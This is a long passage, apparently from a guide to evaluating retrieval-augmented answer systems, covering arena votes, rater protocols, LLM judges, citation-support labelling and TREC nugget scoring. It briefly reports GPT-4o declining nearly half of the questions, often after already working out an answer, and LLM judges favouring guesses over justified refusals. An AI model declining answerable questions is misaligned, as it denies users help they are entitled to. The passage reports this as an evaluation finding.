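A rater who has never heard of the ruling has little reason to choose B. A's citation may also attract votes, since Miroyan and colleagues found that even irrelevant citations were associated with more wins. Both answers are flawed, because A gives the lawyer outdated law and B gives no source to check. The best answer would report what the guide says and warn that the Supreme Court has since changed the rule.

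### What to hold fixed

A team can compare two models as writers by giving both the same passages, as SciArena does. For each question, SciArena's search gathers up to 40 extracts from full papers and 20 abstracts, ranks them and gives the top 30 to both models, according to Zhao and colleagues. To compare two finished products, a team can let each do its own searching, as on Search Arena.

These two designs can favour different models. Suppose that model A is 40 points better than model B on Arena's scale when both have the same passages. Suppose also that one search component, retriever 1, is 60 points better than retriever 2 when the same model writes the answers. If the two effects simply add up, the four possible systems have these scores, counting from the weakest:

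| | Retriever 1 | Retriever 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 0 |

With the same retriever, A wins about 56% of its votes against B. But if one company sells A with retriever 2 and another sells B with retriever 1, A's system is 20 points behind and wins only 47%, even though A is the better model. A customer choosing between the two products should buy B's, but a team that can combine any model with any retriever should choose A with retriever 1, which would beat B's product by 40 points. That team might drop the better model if it saw only the vote on the two products.

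Testing the parts separately also takes fewer votes. The formula used earlier for win rates gives about 1,150 votes to confirm the 20-point gap between the products, about 290 for the 40-point gap between the models, and about 130 for the 60-point gap between the retrievers.

The effects of the model and the retriever aren't always additive, because some models make better use of extra passages than others. In *RAG-QA Arena*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models answer about 16,000 questions from the same retrieved passages. An LLM judge compared each answer with one written by a person. With five passages, GPT-4 Turbo beat the human answer 34.4% of the time and the open model Mixtral 8x22B beat it 34.5% of the time. With ten passages, the figures were 40.6% and 38.1%, a small lead for GPT-4 Turbo. A team can look for such effects by testing all four combinations of model and retriever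 and checking whether A's lead is the same with both retrievers.

The same prompt can affect models differently. Han and colleagues told the models to reason briefly before replying, and to say so if they couldn't find an answer in the passages. GPT-4o declined to answer 48.3% of the questions. The researchers inspected 20 of these replies, and in 16 of them GPT-4o had written down an answer in its reasoning before declining. Without the request to reason, it declined only 16.9% of the time. The researchers removed that request only for GPT-4o, so its first place in their ranking depends partly on a prompt changed to suit it.

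An easier way to find out where errors come from is to change the documents and keep the model the same. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes three versions of each task, in which the model gets no documents, the retrieved documents or reference documents. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no documents, 65% with the retrieved ones and 85% with the reference ones. Better retrieval could raise its score by up to 20 points, but the other 15 points of error would remain even with the reference documents. In the law example, if A answers correctly with no documents and with a current guide, but wrongly with the retrieved 2019 guide, that guide caused the error.

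People can also judge each stage directly. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts decided whether each retrieved passage was relevant, whether the model had cited the relevant ones, and whether the answer was factual and complete. Comparing the information in the retrieved passages with that in the cited ones shows how much the model overlooked. This takes a lot of work, since just checking agreement between the experts covered 2,996 items.

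*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) was a smaller study of retrieved material and cost much less. Three university-educated crowdworkers judged how well 30 reports covered what a reader needed to know, and also rated single passages. The reports came from two search methods and from an ideal set of passages. Each crowdworker spent six to nine hours at £9.50 an hour, so their pay totalled roughly £170 to £260.

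### What raters should see

Han and colleagues showed their raters a question and two answers, but left out the retrieved passages because they were long and might contain errors that would mislead the raters. One of the two answers was always written by human annotators, who had combined short extracts from all the relevant documents into a coherent answer.

Comparing 11 models with the same human answers takes 11 sets of comparisons, while comparing every model with every other takes 55. When Han and colleagues added direct comparisons between the models on 1,400 questions, the final ranking was the same. However, the human answers had an unfair advantage because they drew on every relevant document, while the models had only five or ten passages. Even the best model, GPT-4o with ten passages, beat the human answers just 41.3% of the time and lost 55%, and that gap reflects the search as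 well as the writing.

The bigger drawback is that raters who don't see the passages can't judge whether the passages support an answer. RAG-QA Arena instructed its models to use only the passages, but its raters judged whether the answers were true. Under that setup, B would win in the law example even though only A would have followed the instructions.

Raters therefore need to see the passages each model received, but few would read them all. SciArena's 30 passages can run to about 14,000 tokens, or around 45 minutes of reading, so someone has to mark the relevant parts for raters. If a language model does the marking, it may skip a sentence that contradicts the answer, so the full document should be one click away. The markings should not include a verdict, since raters who saw a fact-checker's verdict often followed it when it was wrong.

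Nothing in the text of the 2019 guide shows that the law has changed, and its date helps only a rater who knows that something happened afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They took 50 pieces of official guidance that a later source had replaced, and asked the same question as if on a date before the change and on a date after it. When the prompt gave only the dates, the models' answers changed little. When it also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model did so in at least 47. Nobody has shown that human raters behave the same way, but a note such as "the Supreme Court overruled this in 2024" is clearly more useful to them than a date alone.

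Raters shouldn't see anything that gives away somebody else's opinion. In *ragR* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating retrieval-augmented systems, the two annotators worked without seeing each other's ratings or the automatic ones. They were also told not to assume that a passage was useful just because the search had ranked it highly. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, law students first collected the documents they thought relevant to a question. The software locked their selection once they asked for an AI answer, so the answer couldn't influence which documents they chose.

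### What to ask, and in what order

A single overall vote can't show that one answer is better supported and the other is correct. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) splits the vote into seven questions, such as which answer covers more of the topic, which is easier to follow and which is better overall. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. Each worker earned $5.50 for 15 pairs, which took 25 minutes on average, or 100 seconds per pair for all seven questions. Five judgments of a pair therefore cost about $1.80 before fees.

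The price is low partly because Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness and agreement with the sources, which they said would require comparing the answer with its sources in detail. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, crowdworkers checked only about 25 sentences an hour. A budget based on the price of preferences would badly underestimate the cost of checking.

A team that wants to judge support has to define it narrowly, or raters will confuse it with truth. The annotators in *ragR* judged each statement only by the supplied passages, "not general truth", and were told not to fill gaps with their own knowledge. By that rule, A's answer is supported and B's is not. *HoH* (2025), a test built around outdated documents, has separate instructions for two questions. One has an LLM judge check whether an answer matches the known correct one, which would favour B. The other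 is for checking whether the answer is the most current one the supplied documents allow, which would favour A.

The team must then decide which question takes priority. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fixed order, in which the judge moves to the next question only if the two answers are equal on the current one.

1. If one answer declines to answer and the other doesn't, the judge decides whether declining was right.
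2. If both give real answers, the one that is more faithful to the documents wins.
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

With this order, nobody has to decide how much extra detail makes up for an invented claim. But it treats the documents as the standard of truth, so A wins at the second step without any check on whether the law has changed. For questions with conflicting documents, *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead favours the answer that gets the facts right and isn't misled by a false document, which would be B.

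Whether support or correctness should come first depends on whether the documents are the final authority. If an employee asks how many days of leave the company allows, the current staff handbook settles the matter, so support should come first. In law or medicine, a new court ruling or clinical trial can supersede any document in the library, so correctness should come first, though a lawyer who has to cite a source may still find a correct answer without one unacceptable.

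Han and colleagues put truthfulness first and used helpfulness to break ties. They also told raters to treat a claim as untruthful if they found it hard to tell whether it was true. This sensibly discourages made-up claims stated confidently, but it also penalises facts that the rater doesn't know. A rater who hadn't heard of the 2024 ruling and had no source to consult would have to mark B's correct answer as untruthful.

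The order of the questions also matters. Raters should judge support before they learn the correct answer, because knowing that A is wrong could make its source look weaker. They should give their overall preference last if the team wants an informed opinion. To find out what ordinary users would choose, the team can ask a separate group who see no passages. The difference between the two groups' votes shows how much the evidence changes people's preferences.

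Raters will still disagree on questions that have a right answer. Two PhD students working for Ahmed and colleagues labeled 200 answers as current, outdated or unclear. They agreed on 76% of them (kappa 0.62), and a third person settled the other 48.

Closely matched answers are even harder to compare. Han and colleagues measured agreement between their LLM judge and the majority of three human raters. Kappa was 0.71 when the choice was between a well-written human answer and a bare list of extracts, but only 0.43 to 0.45 when it was between the human answer and one from a language model.

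LLM judges don't apply ordered criteria reliably. Xu and colleagues tested 20 judges on 2,000 pairs of answers, showing each pair twice with the order swapped and counting a verdict as right only if the judge chose correctly both times. Guessing would score 25%. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. The researchers also had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations to check whether their correct verdicts rested on the right criterion. When this was required too, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Telling the judges exactly which criterion to apply helped only a little.

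Xu and colleagues tested judges that are now old, and current ones are probably better, but newer results on the same pairs are also poor. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most open models and specialised reward models did only slightly better than chance. Many of them favoured shorter answers, while the judges in the earlier study seemed to favour longer ones. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the judge and how it is scored, so a team can't assume it knows whether its own judge favours longer or shorter answers.

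RAG-RewardBench gives somewhat better results, but on clearer cases. Jin and colleagues had four commercial language models rate the answers and discarded the pairs on which they disagreed. For the remaining 1,485 pairs, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. The best of 45 reward models picked the better answer 78.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was only 68.1% on pairs that differed in how precisely the answers cited their sources.

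### Which cases to include

If the search usually finds good documents, a random sample will include few questions for which the documents are missing, contradict each other, contain false information or are out of date. The team has to add some of these questions because they show the difference between a careful system and a careless one.

When the documents don't contain the answer, the right response is often to decline. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) includes contexts with and without enough information, instructs models to reply "I don't know" when the information is insufficient, and sorts the replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know". This is more informative than a vote, because LLM judges tend to prefer any answer to a refusal. In Xu and colleagues' tests, o1 chose correctly 96.0% of the time when the documents contained the answer and declining was a mistake, but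 only 48.4% of the time when they didn't and declining was right. Skywork-70B, a model trained for judging, fell from 82.4% to 11.2%, well below chance. If people have the same preference, votes will reward systems that guess.

RAG-QA Arena shows how refusals can affect a ranking. Llama-3-70B declined 25.7% of the questions and the smaller Llama-3-8B declined 12.6%, yet they beat the human answers almost equally often, 21.7% and 20.4% of the time. If every refusal lost, the larger model won about 29% of the questions it did answer and the smaller one about 23%. The larger model may write better answers but refuse too often, or its refusals may have been justified. The team can tell which only if it knows whether the passages contained the answer to each question, so it should record this before running the test.

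To create conflicting documents, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write false ones and added them to the real ones. This makes it easy to produce many test cases, but the conflicts may be easier or harder to spot than those a firm really has, such as two versions of the same policy, so real examples make a better test where they exist.

Outdated documents can mislead even strong models. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official answer had changed. When they added one outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, a Llama model answered wrongly 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A's error in the law example may therefore be due as much to the firm's prompt as to the model.

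The stronger GPT-5.5 did no better, as an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When models were told to follow the document, the share of correct answers overturned was between 17% and 35% in software but as high as 91% in medicine, so a team should draw its test cases from its own field.

A test with only outdated documents would favour a model that ignores every document. To catch such a model, the team needs matching questions where the document is right and the model's memory is out of date, such as a question about a ruling from last month. On those questions, A would be right and B wrong. A good system has to handle both kinds of question, so the fairest score counts a matched pair only if the system answers both correctly.

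The overall winner also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose A always follows its documents, which are right unless outdated, and B always answers from memory and is right 80% of the time. If 5% of questions return an outdated document, A is right 95% of the time and beats B. If 30% do, A is right only 70% of the time and B wins. The team should therefore report each kind of case separately, and any overall score should weight each kind by how often it occurs in real use.

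### Who should rate

The best raters are people who know the document collection. A lawyer at the firm may know that the guide is out of date, or that the search missed a newer memo. An outsider who sees only the retrieved passages can't notice that something is missing.

SciArena gives some evidence that such knowledge affects votes. Zhao and colleagues had a language model label whether each citation supported the answer. In their Bradley-Terry model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 and irrelevant or contradicting ones −0.154, so the researchers who voted on SciArena penalised bad citations. Search Arena's voters did not, but the difference may also arise because SciArena's answers share the same passages, which could make a misused source easier to notice.

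The team should give raters the trail of evidence as well as access to the documents. In *AGORA* (2026), graduate researchers answered 40 questions about collections of workplace documents, using a text editor and its search function. They got 82.5% right, compared with 60.0% for the strongest language model. When they later followed the reference reasoning for each question, they confirmed all 40 reference answers, including the seven they had first got wrong. Raters who have to find everything themselves will make similar mistakes. *AGORA* also did not give annotators questions they had helped to write, which is a good rule for any firm whose experts wrote the documents.

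LLM judges cannot yet safely replace these raters. Zhao and colleagues tested several on 2,000 SciArena votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, matched the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time. A second researcher agreed 82% of the time, although that figure comes from a different sample that included ties.

### A protocol for a small team

The following plan compares two systems on 400 questions. The sample sizes and times are suggestions, not figures from a published study.

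1. Decide whether the documents or the outside world have the final say, and write down the order of priority for support, correctness and completeness.
2. Take 200 real questions from the system's logs, and let each system answer them with its own search. This tests the complete products.
3. Prepare another 200 questions and give both models the same passages. Use 40 questions for each of five cases: good, missing, conflicting, misleading and outdated documents. Among the good documents, include some that are newer than the models' training data.
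4. Have someone who knows the collection write a short reference answer to each question, mark the evidence, and note any document that a newer one has replaced. Finish this before anyone sees the systems' answers.
5. Remove the systems' names, put both answers in the same plain format and randomise which one appears on the left.
6. Ask raters about support first, with the passages each model received. Then show them the reference answer and ask about correctness, completeness and, last of all, preference. Let them mark both answers as good or both as bad on each question.
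7. Have a second person rate 100 of the 400 pairs independently, and calculate the agreement rate and kappa for each question.

The table estimates the cost at $50 an hour.

| Task | Amount | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers and marked evidence | 400 questions at 10 minutes each | 67 hours | $3,300 |
| Ratings, including the second ones | 500 pairs at 8 minutes each | 67 hours | $3,300 |
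| Total | | 133 hours | about $6,700 |

LMSYS's graduate students took three to five minutes to choose between two answers, so eight minutes is a plausible time for answering four questions with the evidence already marked. Lawyers or doctors would cost several times as much per hour. A trial with 20 pairs would give the team better estimates and reveal any confusing instructions. Five crowdworkers could also vote on each of the 200 product comparisons, without seeing the passages, for about another $370 plus fees at Gienapp and colleagues' rates.

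If one model wins the product test and the other wins the shared-passage test, the search is probably the reason. The team can check by giving each model the other system's passages for the same 200 questions, which completes the two-by-two table of models and search systems. It can reuse the reference answers, so it only has to pay for the extra ratings.

The team can also use the human ratings to check whether an LLM judge is good enough for later tests. RAG-QA Arena's judge cost about $300 per model for some 16,000 comparisons. The team should show the judge each pair in both orders and measure its agreement with the human raters separately for each kind of case, because a judge that does well overall may still rate a guess above a justified refusal.

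A test of this size detects only fairly large differences. If exactly one of the two systems is correct on a quarter of the 200 product questions, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 7 percentage points. The 40-question groups are less precise. A system that fails on 8 of 40 outdated documents could have a true failure rate from about 10% to 35%. Forty questions are enough to spot a system that nearly always repeats outdated advice, but not to rank two that sometimes do. If the systems score within 7 points of each other, doubling the number of questions would reduce the margin only to about 5, so the team might do better to choose on price or speed.

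## How can answers be checked claim by claim?

A vote for one answer over another doesn't show which sentence in the worse answer was at fault or what was missing. Support labelling checks each claim against the source cited for it to find unsupported claims. To find omissions, nugget scoring starts with a list of facts that a good answer needs and counts how many the answer contains.

### Does the cited source support the claim?

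A person or language model splits an answer into claims, compares each claim with the passage it cites, and labels the support. The label is full support if the passage backs the whole claim, partial support if it backs only part, and no support if it backs none. A claim without a citation counts as unsupported.

Suppose a shop's assistant gives this five-sentence answer about returning a faulty kettle.

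| Sentence | What the cited passage contains | Support | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return it within 30 days. | The 30-day limit | Full | 1 |
| Bring the receipt and the original box. | The receipt, but not the box | Partial | 0.5 |
| Refunds take five working days. | Delivery times only | None | 0 |
| Any branch will accept it. | The same rule | Full | 1 |
| The policy also covers sale items. | No citation | None | 0 |

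Precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and recall is the share of claims that have support. With half credit for partial support, the total credit is 2.5, so

precision = 2.5 / 4 citations = 0.625

recall = 2.5 / 5 claims = 0.5

Deleting the uncited sentence would raise recall to 0.625 without changing precision. If the assistant added an irrelevant second citation to the first sentence, precision would fall to 0.5 and recall would stay the same. Search Arena's voters, by contrast, seemed to reward irrelevant citations.

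These labels are based on a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which a claim meets if one could truthfully put "according to this source" in front of it. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had crowdworkers audit commercial search engines that write answers, and scored the engines on precision and recall.

The most detailed recent figures come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year. Many teams' systems answer the same questions from the same collection of documents, and trained NIST assessors judge a sample of the results. TREC added a track for retrieval-augmented systems in 2024. In 2025 that track had 105 requests, each a few sentences long, and answers could be up to 400 words long (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

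The assessors labelled support for 17 of the requests. The best system scored 0.84 on both precision and recall, but the median recall was about 0.41, and several systems scored below 0.1. These scores are probably somewhat too low, because the assessors checked only the first citation in each sentence. They also labelled whole sentences, so one unsupported detail could reduce a long sentence to partial support. The systems were research entries, so the scores may not apply to commercial products.

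The system with the best-supported answers was called "no-llm-refined", which suggests that it worked without a language model. A system that copies sentences from its sources will easily get high support scores, whether or not those sentences answer the question. Assessors found that the answers from "no-llm-refined" contained only 6% of the most important facts that a good answer needed.

### Does the answer contain the facts it needs?

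TREC has used short facts called nuggets to check answers since 2003. An assessor reads the relevant documents, lists the nuggets and marks each one as vital or merely useful. The assessor then reads each system's answer and decides whether it contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all, regardless of wording.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 track. The question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the exchange of goods and enslaved people between Europe, Africa and the Americas. The table shows five of the nuggets and how a language model labelled one answer.

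| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more people | Vital | No |
| Rulers exchanged enslaved people for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial to the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Useful | Partly |

TREC's main score counts only vital nuggets that are fully present. On these five nuggets, the answer would score 2 / 4 = 0.5.

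Nugget scoring also shows which facts an answer is missing, so a team can check whether the retrieved passages contain them and tell whether the search or the model caused the omission.

The drawback is the time it takes. NIST's assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list of nuggets themselves, and about an hour to edit a list that a language model had drafted. At those rates, preparing lists for 100 questions takes about 250 hours by hand or 100 hours with model drafts, before anyone scores an answer.

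In 2025, NIST's assessors scored 20 systems on 22 requests, using edited nuggets. The best, from RMIT University in Melbourne, included 39% of the vital facts, but its support score was only 0.36. No system included more than 30% of the vital facts and also scored above 0.5 on support. Answers that include more facts may combine several sources in one sentence, which would lower their support scores when assessors check only the first citation.

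### Do people and language models give the same labels?

A language model can label an answer in seconds, so it matters how closely its labels match people's. TREC's organisers use Kendall's tau to compare the rankings that two scoring methods produce. Tau is the share of system pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0.

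In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 systems with a fully automatic method, in which GPT-4o wrote the nuggets and labelled the answers. They compared this ranking with two that relied on NIST's assessors. Tau was 0.89 on 36 questions where the assessors had edited drafted nuggets, and 0.73 on 20 questions where they had written their own, so the automatic method reversed roughly 6% and 14% of the pairs of systems. The smaller number of questions explains some of the difference, since tau was 0.83 on a 20-question subset of the first group. The drafts may also have influenced the assessors who edited them.

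Rankings on a single question matched much less well. Average tau ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the nuggets and the scoring rule, so the automatic method reversed about a quarter to a third of the pairs. Errors that cancel out over dozens of questions can easily change which of two answers ranks higher on a single question.

When people edited the nuggets and left only the labelling to GPT-4o, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. A team that can pay for only some human work should probably spend the money on deciding which facts matter.

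The 2025 results are similar. For the 20 systems that NIST's assessors scored, the tau between the human ranking and a fully automatic one is about 0.82, calculated from the published figures. The automatic method put 15 of the 190 pairs of systems in the opposite order.

The scores matched less well than the rankings. With the same edited nuggets, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 systems higher scores than the assessors did. For example, it gave the RMIT system 0.48 where the assessors gave 0.39, and the second-placed system 0.50 where they gave 0.37, which put that system first. In 2024, however, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. It found 27% of the edited nuggets fully present, while the assessors found 36%. An automatic score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it, and scores from different models aren't comparable.

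*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on support labels. It compares GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on about 11,000 pairs of a sentence and the first passage it cites. The next table shows agreement on individual labels for both methods, with kappas calculated from the published percentages. The nugget figures are minimums because they leave out cases where both judges chose "partly".

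| Task | Human labels compared with GPT-4o's | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Assessors worked from scratch | 56% | 0.33 |
| Support | Assessors saw GPT-4o's label first | 72% | 0.57 |
| Nuggets | Assessors had edited the nuggets | At least 71% | At least 0.50 |
| Nuggets | Assessors had written the nuggets | At least 76% | At least 0.56 |

The 72% is weak evidence that GPT-4o was accurate, because the assessors could see its answers. When they worked from scratch, they found no support in 35% of cases, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. GPT-4o often chose "partial support" for passages that shared a claim's theme but didn't back it. It also confused related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists".

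The assessors made mistakes too. They sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on their own knowledge. In one case, an assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages.

Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assuming this person would have accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the assessors about 70%. These estimates depend on one person's judgement, but they are a good reason not to treat a single human label as the truth.

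Rankings of whole systems again matched better than individual labels did, with a tau above 0.79 for support. But averages can still mislead. In 2025, median recall was about 0.55 using labels from the language model GPT-OSS-120B and 0.41 using the assessors' labels. The increase also varied by system, and one that rose from 0.48 to 0.79 overtook another from the same team that rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

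A team can therefore use automatic labels to find large differences between systems over many questions. It still needs people to check a sample of the labels before reporting what share of claims are supported, choosing between two systems that perform similarly, or rejecting a particular answer.

The choice of nuggets can affect scores even more than the labels do. For 25 requests in 2026, TREC scored answers against both human-written nuggets and nuggets generated by a language model. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reports that one system included 46% of the vital facts on the human lists but only 8% of those on the automatic ones, and attributes the drop to automatic labelling. But *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled the answers against both kinds of list, so the difference probably comes from the nuggets.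 The median score across all systems also fell, from 0.49 to 0.16, so the system's low score reflects the automatic lists more than the quality of its answers.

### Do these scores match people's votes?

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, scored about 5,100 Search Arena battles, each with one question and two answers. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 12.5 nuggets per battle, using both answers and the web pages they cited, then checked which nuggets each answer contained. The researchers gave credit for all nuggets, including partial matches, and called a tie when the two scores were within 0.07.

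They also had GPT-4.1 choose the better answer directly, as an ordinary LLM judge. The table covers the 3,475 battles in which the voter picked a winner. The percentages come from the paper's counts, and the judge's ties are approximate.

| Method | Same winner as the voter | Opposite winner | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nugget scores | 53.6% | 23.5% | 22.9% |
| LLM judge | 66.1% | 31.7% | 2.2% |

The judge seems to match voters much better than nugget scores do, mainly because it almost never called a tie. When each method picked a winner, nugget scores matched the voter 70% of the time and the judge matched 68% of the time. Search Arena's experts also matched the original voters 68% of the time, so counting facts predicts a vote about as well as another person's opinion does.

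The scores matched votes just as often when GPT-4.1 wrote the nuggets from the two answers, without the web pages. A nugget could then come from a false claim in one answer, and that answer would get credit for it. The result fits the idea that people prefer answers with more information, but it can't show whether they check facts or prefer accurate information.

Nugget scores and votes gave opposite winners in 19% of all battles on ambiguous questions, compared with 15% on questions that needed a lot of knowledge. This gap is small enough to be due to chance, but one example shows how ambiguity can cause a mismatch. When a user typed only "Potatoes", one answer covered history and nutrition and got the higher nugget score, while the other covered varieties and cooking and got the vote. Neither answer was wrong, and a list of facts can't show which subject the user had in mind.

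The 2026 TREC results include a clearer conflict. Zendel and colleagues entered several systems, including one that used GLM-5, an open model, and one that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. NIST's assessors compared the answers of these two systems head to head with other teams' answers. In the first batch of requests, assessors only compared the answers. In the second, they wrote nuggets from the documents before comparing. The ratings are Bradley-Terry scores, fitted separately for each batch.

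| Batch | Measure | GLM-5 system | Sol system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 17 requests | Vital items covered | 85% | 89% |
| First, 17 requests | Human rating | 1,213 | 1,063 |
| Second, 25 requests | Vital nuggets covered | 55% | 68% |
| Second, 25 requests | Human rating | 1,049 | 1,125 |

In the first batch, assessors clearly preferred the GLM-5 system to the Sol system, even though it covered slightly less. If the ratings use the same scale as Arena's, the 150-point gap between them means the GLM-5 system would win about 70% of votes against the Sol system. On a request about school safety, the GLM-5 system covered only a third of the items but won 13 of its 14 comparisons. The Sol system covered five-sixths of the items and won six, lost six and tied two.

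The GLM-5 system's answers were easier to read, averaging 22 words per sentence compared with 35. This could explain the preference, but the system didn't win by more on requests where its readability advantage was larger. Seventeen requests are too few to separate the effect of readability from that of tone or structure.

The preference reversed in the second batch, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Writing nuggets first may have made assessors pay more attention to missing facts. But the requests also changed, and the Sol system's lead in vital facts grew from 4 percentage points to 13, which might have swayed assessors under either procedure. After a reviewing step called for a citation in the opening sentence of one report, the GLM-5 system replaced the whole 922-word report with that sentence, so it lost all eight comparisons.

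### What can a high score hide?

A claim can be fully supported by the source documents and still be false, like Model A's in the law-firm example. Nuggets have the same weakness if they come from the same documents. A nugget list based on the firm's old guide would include the outdated rule as vital, and Model B would lose marks for leaving it out.

Nugget scores also don't account for anything else in an answer. An answer with every vital fact and ten invented claims gets a perfect score, and so does one with every vital fact and a lot of padding. In the 2026 results, longer answers tended to cover more nuggets, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 on the automatic lists. Support labelling can catch the invented claims, but neither method measures whether an answer is clear, suits the reader or gives advice that works. Votes can reflect those qualities, so they remain useful alongside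 the other two scores.

An LLM judge needs the cited passages to label whether they support a claim. Without them, it has to rely on its training and on how the answer looks. On SciArena, for example, the LLM judges that Hou and colleagues tested rewarded varied citations about three to four times as strongly as the researchers who voted did. *CiteGuard* (2025) proposes giving the judge a search tool when the original passages are unavailable.

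Judges that see only the answers also disagree with people about which one is more truthful. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators decided which of two answers was more truthful for 2,205 pairs in seven languages, looking up facts when necessary. The researchers compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with the annotators' using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "A", "B" and "tie" and reaches 100 when every verdict matches. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.2 on truthfulness, while calling every pair a tie would score 27.8. The annotators may not have applied the same standard in every language, since they called 28% of pairs a tie in Yoruba and 99% in Spanish. Newer judges may do better, but they would still need to see the source to know what it contains.

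A saved web address isn't always enough to recover the source a model cited. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues downloaded the pages cited in Search Arena, about 16% yielded almost no text, often because a link had expired or a site had blocked access. Other pages may have changed since the model read them. A team that plans to check claims later should save the exact passages the model read with each answer.
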